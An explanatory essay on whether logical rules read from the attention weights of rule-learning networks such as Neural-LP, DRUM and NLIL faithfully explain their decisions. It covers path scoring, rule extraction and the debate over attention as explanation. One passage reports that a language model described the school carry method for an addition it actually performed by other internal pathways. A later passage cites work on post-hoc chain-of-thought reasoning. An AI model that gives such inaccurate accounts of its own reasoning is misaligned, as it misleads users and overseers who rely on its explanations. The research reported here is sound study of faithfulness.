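# Do logical rules read from a neural network's attention weights explain its decisions?

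## Relations, rules, attention and the meaning of "faithful"

Blocks World is a simple simulated environment in which a program moves lettered blocks, one at a time, onto each other or onto the floor. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to do the moving. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training, not from instructions that somebody wrote.) For the task of putting one particular block on another, they offered this rule as a reason for the network's moves:

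Move(X, Y) ← GoalOn(X, Y)

The arrow runs from condition to action, so the rule means that if the goal is to have X on Y, move X onto Y. After training, the researchers calculated this rule from the network's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each relation between the blocks counts. They picked it by hand from the rules with the highest weights. They class the network as interpretable by design, but also write that the rules are "not always true and need to be selected by a human".

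This rule might count as the real reason for a move if the network makes the move whenever the goal calls for it. A stricter test is whether the goal produces the move inside the network, so that altering the goal there alters the move. A more lenient test is whether the rule sounds right. A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another, and much of the disagreement about "explainable" networks comes from people using different tests.

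The block-moving network belongs to a family of methods that goes back to Neural-LP. Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017) designed Neural-LP to fill gaps in large collections of facts, and described it in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*. They wanted logical rules because people can read them and the rules carry over to new data. For example, if a company has an office in a city, and the city is in a country, then the company has an office in that country. This rule also holds for companies that were not in the training data.

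### Relations as matrices

Suppose Ann and Bob are the parents of Cleo and Dan, and Ann also has a daughter, Eve, with someone who does not appear in the records. A predicate is a named property or relation that holds or fails for given objects. ParentOf is a predicate, and ParentOf(Ann, Cleo) is a fact. The facts form a knowledge graph when drawn as people joined by labelled arrows. A relational path is a chain of relations leading from one object to another, such as the ChildOf arrow from Cleo to Ann followed by the ParentOf arrow from Ann to Eve.

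An if-then rule whose condition is such a path is a path rule:

Sibling(x, y) ← ChildOf(x, z) ∧ ParentOf(z, y)

The conclusion on the left is the head of the rule and the condition on the right is its body. The sign ∧ means "and", and x, y and z stand for any objects. In most of the literature, these rules are called "chain-like" because each relation in the body starts where the previous one ended. Longer rules add links. The form is quite restrictive. Yang and Song (2019), in *Learn to Explain Efficiently via Neural Logic Inductive Learning*, give the example of recognising a person in a photograph as something that is inside a car and has clothing on it. Both conditions branch out from the same object, so no single chain can hold them. The sibling rule also wrongly makes Cleo her own sibling, because nothing in it requires x and y to differ.

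To let a network work with relations, researchers store each predicate as a matrix of 0s and 1s, with one row and one column per object. The entry in Ann's row and Cleo's column is 1 if ParentOf(Ann, Cleo) is among the facts.

| ParentOf | Ann | Bob | Cleo | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
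| Eve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The matrix for ChildOf is the same table with rows and columns swapped. A property of a single object, such as being a doctor, can also be written as a matrix, with 1s only on the diagonal.

Following a path now amounts to multiplying matrices. To get the entry for Cleo and Dan in the product ChildOf × ParentOf, one goes through every possible person z in between, multiplies the entry ChildOf(Cleo, z) by the entry ParentOf(z, Dan), and adds up the results. Ann contributes 1 × 1, Bob contributes 1 × 1 and everybody else contributes 0, so the entry is 2. For Cleo and Eve only Ann contributes, and the entry is 1. Among the three children the product looks like this (all its other entries are 0):

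| ChildOf × ParentOf | Cleo | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dan | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Eve | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Yang and colleagues use the fact that the non-zero entries pick out exactly the pairs for which the body of the rule holds. Yang and Song add that the size of an entry is the number of different paths between the two objects. Here a 2 between two different children marks full siblings and a 1 marks half-siblings, but the rule does not preserve that distinction. In Datalog, the standard language for such if-then rules, a rule fires if its body has at least one match, and further matches change nothing. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik proved in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* that no set of Datalog rules can reproduce certain Neural-LP networks, because the networks count matches while the rules only check whether one exists.

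### Attention as a share in a sum

So far a person has chosen which two matrices to multiply. A network has to learn this choice during training, which makes many small adjustments to numbers. Small adjustments cannot gradually improve an all-or-nothing choice of one matrix, so the network instead uses all the matrices at every step, in learned proportions called attention weights.

The network first computes a score for each predicate, which can be any number, and then converts the scores into shares with a function called softmax:

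weightₖ = exp(scoreₖ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

Every share comes out positive and together they add up to 1. Suppose that at some step the scores are 2 for ChildOf, 1 for ParentOf and 0 for MarriedTo. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In place of a single relation the network then uses the mixture

0.67 × ChildOf + 0.24 × ParentOf + 0.09 × MarriedTo

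as the matrix for that step. It is tempting to read this as "the network follows ChildOf here", and a rule extracted from the weights would probably have ChildOf in that position. But softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the other relations stay in the calculation. Neural-LP keeps the whole mixture even after training has finished. Yang and colleagues decided against rounding the largest weight up to 1 because they regard the weights as degrees of confidence in many rules at once, and not as a blurred version of one rule.

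A second reason for care is that a weight is a relation's share of the mixture, which can differ from its share of the credit for a particular result. For example, Ann is nobody's child in this graph and has no recorded marriage. Her row in the ChildOf matrix contains only zeros, so ChildOf contributes nothing for her despite its weight of 0.67. Everything the step finds for Ann comes through ParentOf, which has a weight of 0.24. The relation with the largest weight is the one the network favours in general at that step, but whether it contributes anything to a particular result depends on the facts in the graph.

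### Three standards for an explanation

**Input-output faithfulness** concerns only what goes into the network and what comes out. Its definition comes from work in logic, where Tena Cucala and colleagues objected that researchers kept describing extracted rules as "explaining" a model while checking them by little more than reading them over. Write rules(D) for the facts that a set of rules derives from a dataset D in one round of application. Write model(D) for the facts that the model predicts from D, that is, those whose score exceeds a fixed decision threshold. Then the rule set is

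- sound for the model if rules(D) ⊆ model(D) for every dataset D;
- complete for the model if model(D) ⊆ rules(D) for every dataset D.

On every dataset, a sound rule set derives only what the model predicts, and a complete one derives everything the model predicts. A rule set with both properties is faithful in the input-output sense. Because soundness must hold on every dataset, agreement on a test set, however large, does not establish it, but a single dataset on which the rules derive something the model does not predict refutes it. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, still use these definitions and treat soundness as a condition for rules to express the model's reasons at all.

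*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a medical example. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and she has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. A hypothetical model diagnoses her with flu only. The rule "if a patient has a symptom and the symptom indicates a disease, diagnose the disease" is medically plausible and yields the flu diagnosis, but it is unsound because it also yields tuberculosis, which the model did not predict. The rule that Wang and colleagues give as the proper explanation also requires that the patient has had contact with someone who has the same disease. A rule set with no rule that yields Alice's flu diagnosis would be incomplete and would leave the diagnosis unexplained.

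An explanation has **causal faithfulness** if the parts of the model it names are the ones that turn the input into the decision. Researchers can test this by intervening on those parts and observing the result. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such an intervention on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or it could be following two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. When the researchers replaced the internal activity that represented Texas with the activity for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the middle step to produce its answer, and it is more direct than any evidence from comparing questions with answers.

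The same research contains a clear example of an explanation that passes one standard and fails another. The model correctly adds 36 and 59. When asked how it got 95, it describes the method taught in school, with a 1 carried from the units to the tens. The researchers found that the model instead uses one pathway to estimate the sum roughly and another to work out the last digit exactly. The school method gives the same result as the model on every sum the model gets right, so comparing outputs on those sums would not reveal that the explanation is a false account of how the model produced its answer.

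Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out the causal standard for the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before answering. They require that changing a step should affect the conclusion, that the conclusion should really depend on the stated steps, and that the account should leave out no critical cause, though it need not include every internal calculation. They call an explanation "complete" when it discloses all the important causes, and "sound" when its reasoning is correct by the usual norms, such as those of logic. These meanings differ from the ones used for rule sets, where both terms refer to comparing a rule set and a model on every dataset.

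**Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation looks to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers routinely confuse the two. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they already understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility. Even if explanations help users, that is little evidence that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to trust the explanations that look better, even though the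 highlighting would have no connection with how the system reached its answers.

An explanation can also be faithful and look absurd. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a project from the mid-1990s in which a rule-based system learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors would reject this rule, but it was part of the system itself and so faithfully described what the system would do. It also reflected a real pattern in the data, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. The rule led the researchers to hold back their more accurate neural networks, which had surely learned the same pattern and perhaps others that nobody could see. They would have missed this warning if they had kept only the rules that looked sensible.

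Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They recommend asking instead how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. This is sensible advice for most kinds of explanation, but logical rules are a partial exception, because an exact match between a rule set and a model is well defined and can sometimes be proved. Where the match fails, one can still count how many of the model's predictions the rules recover.

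### Built in, or made afterwards

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, which means that people can understand how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which people or programs produce after training and may reveal little about the model's mechanism. In one example, a program learns to play a game, and a separate model learns to put the program's strategy into words by imitating explanations from human players. These explanations may be very plausible, but Lipton warns that they may not describe the program's decisions faithfully, because the second model learned only to sound like the players.

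When that happens, the explanation is a post-hoc rationalisation, meaning a plausible account, given after a decision, that does not describe what produced it. An account given afterwards can still be accurate, so a rationalisation is defined by giving the wrong causes rather than by its timing. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the similar term "post-hoc reasoning" only for timing, to describe cases where a language model's answer is already fixed before it writes out its reasoning.

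Rules taken from attention do not fit neatly into either of Lipton's categories, built-in interpretability and after-the-fact explanation. Ma and colleagues class their network as built-in, and the attention weights are part of the running computation, but the rules are produced afterwards, when someone multiplies the weights together and chooses which results to print. Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other, and for these rules the test has to cover each stage between the weights and the printed rule.

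Such a rule therefore explains a decision only if four conditions hold. The attention weights have to drive the network's output. The rule has to preserve what the weights do, even though it names one relation per step where the network mixes many. Any layers after the weighted paths have to carry the rule's conclusion through to the final decision. And the person who selects the rules has to choose those that the network relies on, which may not be the ones that read well. The rule "Move X onto Y if the goal is X on Y" reads well, but that is evidence only of its plausibility.

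## How a network scores relational paths and how rules are read from the scores

Neural-LP and its successors score pairs of objects in much the same way. For a target relation, such as "x is an uncle of y", the network follows many relational paths at once and adds up their contributions to each pair's score. The extracted rules are these paths, and their confidences come from the weights in the sum.

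### From a start object to a score

Take the family of Ann and Bob again, and add Frank, who is Ann's brother. The graph now has two predicates: ParentOf, which holds for the same pairs as before, and BrotherOf, which links Frank to Ann, and Dan to Cleo and Eve. Suppose a network has learned to predict uncles from paths of at most two steps, with these (invented) weights:

| Predicate attention | BrotherOf | ParentOf |
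|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Step 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Its path attention, which sets how much paths of each length count, is 0.25 for length one and 0.75 for length two.

To find out whose uncle Frank is, the network starts with a one-hot vector, a list that holds a 1 for Frank and a 0 for everyone else. Multiplying the list by a predicate's matrix moves the 1 along that predicate's arrows. At step 1 the network multiplies the list by the mixture 0.8 × BrotherOf + 0.2 × ParentOf. Frank is Ann's brother and has no children, so the list now holds 0.8 for Ann and 0 for the rest. At step 2 the network multiplies by 0.1 × BrotherOf + 0.9 × ParentOf. Ann is nobody's brother and has three children, so each child gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

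The network then combines the two lists. Ann's 0.8 came after one step, so it is multiplied by a weight of 0.25, which gives 0.20. The children's 0.72 came after two steps and is multiplied by 0.75, which gives 0.54. Frank therefore scores 0.54 as an uncle of Cleo, Dan and Eve, and 0.20 as an uncle of his sister Ann. A decision threshold of 0.3 would give the right answers, but a threshold of 0.1 would also wrongly make him Ann's uncle.

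The same calculation for all start objects at once is

κ = Σ_t′ s_ψ(t′) · Π_t≤t′ ( Σ_k s_φ,k(t) · M_k )

- M_k is the matrix of 0s and 1s for predicate number k.
- s_φ,k(t) is the predicate attention, the weight of predicate k at step t. The inner sum over k is the mixture for that step.
- Π_t≤t′ multiplies the mixtures for steps 1 to t′ in order, which follows all paths of length t′ at once.
- s_ψ(t′) is the path attention, the weight of paths of length t′. The outer sum runs over all lengths from 1 up to a maximum, T.
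- κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the resulting matrix, with one row and one column per object.

The score of a pair (x, y) is the entry of κ in x's row and y's column, or score(x, y) = v_xᵀ κ v_y, where v_x and v_y are the one-hot vectors of the two objects. Yang and Song use this formula to describe the whole family of methods, and Ma and colleagues use it in their block-moving network with paths of up to four steps. Yang and Song put the start vector on the right of the matrices, while Ma and colleagues put it on the left, as in the formula above, so that a path reads from left to right.

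In their experiments on completing knowledge graphs, Yang and colleagues used three quarters of the training facts as the graph and the rest as questions. They trained the network by adjusting its weights to raise the scores of the right answers. At each step, a relation can gain weight only if others lose weight. Yang and Song also train the network to give low scores to pairs that are missing from the graph. Without these pairs, it could learn trivial rules that are always true.

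### The six rules in the uncle network

Multiplying out the brackets in the formula turns κ into a sum over separate paths. Each path corresponds to one path rule, and the number in front of it is the rule's confidence. It is the product of the predicate attention at each step and the path attention for that length. The uncle network contains six rules:

| Condition for "x is an uncle of y" | Calculation | Confidence | Whom it picks out |
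|---|---|---|---|
| BrotherOf(x, z) ∧ ParentOf(z, y) | 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.54 | uncles |
| BrotherOf(x, y) | 0.25 × 0.8 | 0.20 | brothers |
| ParentOf(x, z) ∧ ParentOf(z, y) | 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.135 | grandparents |
| BrotherOf(x, z) ∧ BrotherOf(z, y) | 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.06 | brothers, or x himself |
| ParentOf(x, y) | 0.25 × 0.2 | 0.05 | parents |
| ParentOf(x, z) ∧ BrotherOf(z, y) | 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.015 | parents or step-parents |

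The confidences add up to 1 because the weights at each step add up to 1, and so do the weights for the two lengths. Reporting only the top rule therefore leaves out 0.46 of the total, all of which belongs to false rules about uncles.

How much the omission matters depends on the pair. A pair's score is the sum of the confidences of all the rules whose conditions it meets, with each rule counted once for every path that matches it. For Frank and Cleo, the top rule supplies the whole score of 0.54. Ann and Cleo score 0.065, with 0.05 from the fifth rule and 0.015 from the sixth, through Dan. The top rule contributes nothing to Ann and Cleo's score, so it cannot explain that score.

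### Turning the weights into a list

Neural-LP includes a procedure that lists every rule. It starts with one empty rule of confidence 1. At each step it copies every partial rule once for each relation, adds the relation to the copy and multiplies the copy's confidence by the relation's weight. It also multiplies by the weights that govern path length. Yang and colleagues published the procedure without a cut-off. Tena Cucala and colleagues restate it with an extraction threshold, which a rule's confidence must exceed for the rule to be listed. With a threshold of 0.5, the uncle network yields only the correct rule. With 0.1 it yields three rules, two of which wrongly classify brothers and grandparents as uncles. The network is the same in both cases, so a list with only correct rules may just reflect a high threshold.

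A second option is to sample rules. Yang and Song point out that the weights at a step form a probability distribution, and that the mixture is the average matrix obtained by drawing relations from that distribution. One can therefore draw a path length at random, then a relation for each step, and write down the resulting rule. For the uncle network, this gives the correct rule 54% of the time and "brothers are uncles" 20% of the time. Over many draws the frequencies match the confidences, but a single draw gives a false rule nearly half the time.

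Yang and Song keep only the largest weight at each choice. They are interested in the best rules, and they report that the weights usually become highly concentrated by the end of training. If the weights are concentrated enough, ignoring the smaller ones loses little. For example, a two-step rule whose three weights are all 0.99 has a confidence of 0.97. But the weights have to be very concentrated, because a rule's confidence is the product of its weights. The largest weights in the uncle network are 0.75, 0.8 and 0.9. Although each looks like a clear preference, together they give a confidence of 0.54.

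Keeping the largest weights can also miss the rule with the highest confidence. Suppose the path attention were 0.45 for length one and 0.55 for length two, and ParentOf had a weight of only 0.6 at step 2. The method would still choose BrotherOf and then ParentOf, a rule with a confidence of 0.55 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.264. The one-step rule BrotherOf would have a confidence of 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. This can happen because the attention on a longer path length is divided among more rules.

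### Neural-LP: attention as confidence

In Neural-LP, a separate part of the network called the controller produces the weights. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward, so the weights at step 2 can depend on those at step 1. Its input is the target relation, such as UncleOf, repeated at each step and then followed by a marker that the path is complete.

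Yang and colleagues feed the controller only the relation, not the start object, and a footnote explains that by "query" they mean a relation. The uncle weights would therefore be the same for Frank as for anyone else, and a rule read from them would describe how the network treats uncles in general. Yang and Song describe Neural-LP as if the input included the start object, and criticize its rules for holding only for one question at a time. The exception is an experiment with questions about films, phrased partly in ordinary language, where the controller's input is an average of learned vectors for the words in the question, so different wording can produce different weights.

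Neural-LP is also somewhat more flexible than the formula for κ, because it stores the result of every step and applies each new step to a weighted mixture of all the earlier results, including the start vector. Step 2 can therefore act directly on the start object, so "brothers are uncles" can arise from the weights of either step 1 or step 2. Tena Cucala and colleagues note that one rule can arise in several such ways, each with its own confidence. The extraction procedure treats these confidences separately, while the network adds them. If a rule arises in two ways with a confidence of 0.3 each, an extraction threshold of 0.5 excludes it, although it adds 0.6 to the score.

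Yang and colleagues write that their attention weights "have semantic meanings", unlike those in earlier networks that learned to write small programs. A rule's confidence is the amount it adds to the score of each answer it implies.

This meaning differs from the usual one. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining*, a survey chapter by Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues (2024), defines a rule's standard confidence as the share of pairs meeting its condition for which the graph also contains its conclusion. Suppose the family's graph records Frank as the uncle of all three children. "A parent's brother is an uncle" then applies to three pairs and is right each time, so its standard confidence is 1. "Brothers are uncles" also applies to three pairs but is never right, so its standard confidence is 0. The scores read from the attention weights are 0.54 and 0.20. The 0.20 is the amount the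 network adds to the score of any pair where x is y's brother, and it does not mean that brothers are uncles a fifth of the time.

The published confidences are also easy to misread, because Yang and colleagues divide each one by the largest confidence for the same target relation. For the place where somebody married, the rule "a place inside the country of their nationality" gets 1.00. A rule that simply gives the country of nationality as the answer gets 0.35, and "a place inside an area where they have lived" gets 0.24. The top rule always gets 1.00, however low its confidence was before the division. The same division would raise the correct rule in the uncle network from 0.54 to 1.00.

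The undivided rule confidences are often tiny. Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural-LP networks with paths of up to three steps, where the confidence of a three-step rule is the product of seven weights. These weights are typically below 0.5, and 0.5⁷ is about 0.008, so the number of extracted rules fell quickly once the extraction threshold reached 0.01.

### DRUM: wrong rules that share a step with right ones

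The network could store a separate, adjustable confidence for every rule. Yang and colleagues start from this design but abandon it because there is no smooth way to search through separate rules. There are also too many rules. FB15K-237, a widely used test collection of general facts, has 237 relations, which can form about 13.4 million chains of up to three steps. The formula for κ needs only 714 weights for each target relation, with 237 for each of the three steps and one for each of the three possible lengths.

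The price is that the confidences cannot vary independently, because all 13.4 million of them are products of the same 714 numbers. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019), in *DRUM*, worked out what follows from this. An uncle can be a parent's brother, but he can also be an aunt's husband. Suppose the network has to learn both rules and gives them equal weight:

- at step 1, 0.5 for BrotherOf and 0.5 for HusbandOf;
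- at step 2, 0.5 for ParentOf and 0.5 for AuntOf.

If we count only paths of length two, each of the two correct rules has a confidence of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and so do two unwanted rules. HusbandOf followed by ParentOf picks out a mother's husband, who is usually the child's father. BrotherOf followed by AuntOf picks out an aunt's brother, who may also be the father. No choice of weights removes the unwanted rules while keeping both correct ones, because the weights at step 2 do not depend on the relation used at step 1.

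Sadeghian and colleagues prove the general version. Any rule of the maximum length can be turned into any other by changing one relation at a time, without any rule on the way having lower confidence than the weaker of the two. A rule's confidence is the product of one weight for each step, so replacing a relation with the one that has the largest weight at that step never lowers it. Doing this at every step turns both rules into the same top rule, which joins the two sequences. If the two original rules have three steps and share none of them, there are at least two rules in between. If only the original two are correct, those in between are errors with at least as much confidence as the weaker correct rule. Sadeghian and colleagues conclude that a rule may rank highly just because it shares a relation with a good rule, so confidence is not a direct indicator of importance.

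Sadeghian and colleagues give an example from a dataset of family relations. Neural-LP's top rule for "son" is that a brother of somebody's son is also that person's son, which is correct. Its second rule is false: if B is A's brother, then B is A's son. They attribute this to the BrotherOf condition that the two rules share. The example fits the idea, but the theorem doesn't imply it, because for Neural-LP the theorem covers only rules of the maximum length, and the false rule has one step while the correct one has two. Training could have suppressed the shorter rule through Neural-LP's separate weights for path length.

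DRUM, Sadeghian and colleagues' method, runs several sub-models in parallel, each with its own weights, and adds up their results. One sub-model can put nearly all its weight on BrotherOf and then ParentOf, and another on HusbandOf and then AuntOf, which leaves almost nothing for the mixed rules. A second theorem shows that with enough sub-models, DRUM can represent any set of path rules, with any confidences, without adding other rules. The proof uses one sub-model per rule and shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Sadeghian and colleagues used three or four sub-models in their experiments, so a relation with more correct rules than that can run into the same problem.

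Adding sub-models improved the predictions. On the family data with rules of up to three steps, DRUM ranked the right answer first in 85% of cases with one sub-model and in 91% with four, compared with 80% for Neural-LP. DRUM also differs from Neural-LP in other ways, so comparing one sub-model with four gives a better measure of what the sub-models add. For instance, DRUM's controller processes the path in both directions, so the weights at each step can depend on the relations on either side. These figures measure how well the networks rank answers, and a network can improve at that without having a better list of rules.

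Unlike Neural-LP, DRUM has no path attention. It handles short rules by adding an artificial relation that links every object to itself, so a one-step rule becomes a two-step rule that stays in place for one of the steps. That step can come before or after the real one, and the network's score includes both versions. According to the formal account by Wang and colleagues, DRUM's extraction procedure adds up the rule's confidence over the sub-models for each version, then reports only the larger total. As with Neural-LP, the confidence reported for a short rule can therefore be lower than what the rule contributes to the score.

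False rules also appear near the top of the list in later work. *An original model for multi-target learning of logical rules for knowledge graph* (2021) presents MPLR, a successor to Neural-LP, and marks several of MPLR's top rules for family relations as logically incorrect. The paper attributes these errors to the limited range of rules that the model can express, but still describes the model as strongly interpretable.

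Such rules describe the network even when they look like faults in the extraction, because the theorem is about the network's own weights. A network that gives "brothers are uncles" a confidence of 0.20 adds 0.20 to the score of every brother. Deleting the rule would make the list more sensible but less accurate as a description of the network. Morris and Horrocks found even stranger rules in graph neural networks, a different type of model that updates each object's representation from those of its neighbours. From networks trained on one set of Freebase facts, they extracted an average of 29 rules with no condition, which assert their conclusion whatever the data. They call these rules "clearly absurd", but they had proved that the rules were sound for the networks, and they argue that the purpose of sound rules is to expose such problems.

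### NLIL: weights that depend only on the target

Yang and Song wanted the explanation of a relation to stay the same from one question to the next, so their method, NLIL (Neural Logic Inductive Learning), produces rules separately from applying them. The network computes the weights for a target relation from learned vectors for the target and all other predicates, plus two placeholders for the objects x and y. It receives no actual objects until it applies the weights to batches of real pairs.

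The weights come from three stacked transformers, the type of network that also underlies today's language models. A transformer uses attention weights internally to set how much each of its inputs counts. In NLIL, the transformers first run a version of the path calculation on vectors that stand for the predicates. NLIL then reuses their attention weights to weight the predicate matrices in the actual calculation on the graph.

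NLIL can go beyond single chains by building several conditions, each with its own paths, and joining them with a numerical "and" (multiply the two scores) and "not" (subtract the score from 1). This lets it express the rule about a person who is inside a car and has clothing on. The attention weights then determine more choices: which relation to follow at each step, how long each path should be, which conditions to combine and which combination to use in the end. If the weights are spread out at any of these levels, the single printed rule omits part of the network's computation.

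NLIL's wider range of rules did not improve its accuracy on FB15K-237. It placed the right answer among its top ten in 32.4% of cases, against 36.2% for Neural-LP, though it trained about three times as fast. Yang and Song explain that most of the useful rules in such datasets are simple chains, which Neural-LP can already find. Before testing, they replace each weighted mixture with its highest-weighted component, so NLIL's results come from the extracted rules themselves.

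## Whether attention weights drive the output

A rule read from attention weights can explain a decision only if the weights affect that decision. In 2019, researchers argued over whether the weights do, mostly through experiments on networks that classify text. Transformers have since replaced most of those networks, but newer studies still use the same methods.

The 2019 networks shared a basic design. An encoder turned each word into a list of numbers, called its hidden state. Attention assigned each hidden state a weight, and the network multiplied the hidden states by their weights and added them up. A final layer turned the sum into a prediction, such as "negative review". Developers often displayed the weights as a heatmap over the text, and readers took the highlighted words as the reasons for the prediction.

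### Shuffling, replacing and removing weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, changing the attention should change the prediction. They shuffled trained networks' attention weights among the words of each text 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed. One network gave a scathing film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its heatmap highlighted the word "waste". Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006.

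Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, which for classification meant a change of at most 0.01. They measured the difference on a scale from 0, for identical weights, to about 0.69, for weights with no overlap. For many texts, they found weights near the top of the scale. In the film review, the replacement weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the prediction was still 0.01. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible, so highlighting either one is misleading.

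One exception was finding diabetes diagnoses in hospital notes. When a network had classified a patient as diabetic, shuffling its attention changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because only a few words in the notes are strong evidence of diabetes, and the network has to pick them out.

They also compared the attention weights with another measure of a word's importance, the gradient, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in that word. For film reviews, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These networks had a recurrent encoder, which reads the text in both directions, so every hidden state can contain information from every word. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65 for film reviews, and from about 0.1 to 0.65 for messages about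 baseball and hockey.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They ignored how the encoder had computed the hidden states and tested only whether attention ranks them by their importance to the prediction. To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. Removing the state with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases the network still chose the same category. Redundancy may be part of the reason. A question about sports can contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, so the network can lose any one of them and still identify it.

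Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing states, starting with the highest weight, until the decision changed. This often took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking the states by gradient usually took even fewer. In ten of their 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking took fewer removals than the attention ranking for over half of the test texts. In models without an encoder, ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradient, or better.

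### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. They also objected to how Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights. In a working network, the weights are calculated by a component trained together with the network's other layers. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and searched for new weights separately for each text. The average film review in their data has 179 words, so it is not surprising that many combinations of 179 weights lead to the same output.

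A fairer test would use a complete network that itself produces weights different from the original's for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such networks to copy the original's predictions while making their attention as different as possible. This was harder than finding different weights for one text at a time, but possible. On film reviews, one network's weights were an average distance of 0.615 from the original's, close to the maximum of 0.69. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original.

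Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the rival weights were as good as the original ones at marking informative words. They built a simple diagnostic network that looks at each word separately, and they fixed its attention in advance. These are its F1 scores on three of their tasks:

| Source of the fixed weights | Diabetes | Film reviews | Short film comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
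| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Rival network | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

On film reviews and comments, the rival weights performed worse than weighting all words equally. But in classifying types of anaemia, they worked as well as the original weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the original network with all attention weights equal. On news articles, its F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They conclude that such tasks are unsuitable for settling the debate, because a network that does not need attention will perform about as well however its attention weights are changed. This is a fair point about the experiments, but it does not help anyone who has been relying on a heatmap of such a network's attention weights.

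Despite their opposing titles, both sides found that very different weights can go with the same predictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of ways to credit inputs for a prediction, still gives this as the main mathematical objection to using attention for that purpose. The finding means that the weights can't be inferred from the predictions, but they may still affect the output of a particular network. Wiegreffe and Pinter's rival, for example, is a different network whose weights may well drive its output. The diagnostic network shows that the original weights mark useful words, which they could do even if the original network hardly depended on those weights. The most direct evidence comes from changing the weights inside one network and observing the output, and in 2019 the results depended on the task and the encoder.

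### Why the encoder makes such a difference

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explained why shuffling the weights so often has little effect. Because the final layer of these networks is linear, the score can be rewritten as

score = Σᵢ weightᵢ × scoreᵢ

where scoreᵢ is the score the network would give if all its attention were on word i. This is a weighted average. If three words have individual scores of 2, 2 and 2, the result is 2 whatever the weights are. If the scores are 2, 0 and 0, the result depends entirely on how much weight the first word gets.

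Tutek and Šnajder found that ordinary recurrent networks often spread the evidence across the text, so even the hidden states of neutral words point to the final answer. On news articles, a single hidden state gave the predicted category an average probability of 0.887. When they trained the network to keep each hidden state close to its own word, the average fell to 0.615 and the attention weights had more effect on the output. On film reviews, shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 43 points (out of 100) after this training, compared with 13 before. With the weights unshuffled, the training lowered F1 only from 88.3 to 87.1.

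This also explains why Jain and Wallace got better results with a word-by-word encoder, and Serrano and Smith with no encoder. Even with a recurrent encoder, though, the weights are not necessarily arbitrary. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) estimated how much information each hidden state carries about the output. For one common type of attention, states with higher weights tended to carry more information, but ranking states by weight became unreliable when the weights were similar.

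### Changing attention in newer models

A transformer has many attention heads across many layers, and each head has its own set of weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews how researchers moved from looking at these weights to switching off whole heads and measuring what changes. This tests what a head contributes, which is not quite the same as testing whether its weights identify the right inputs.

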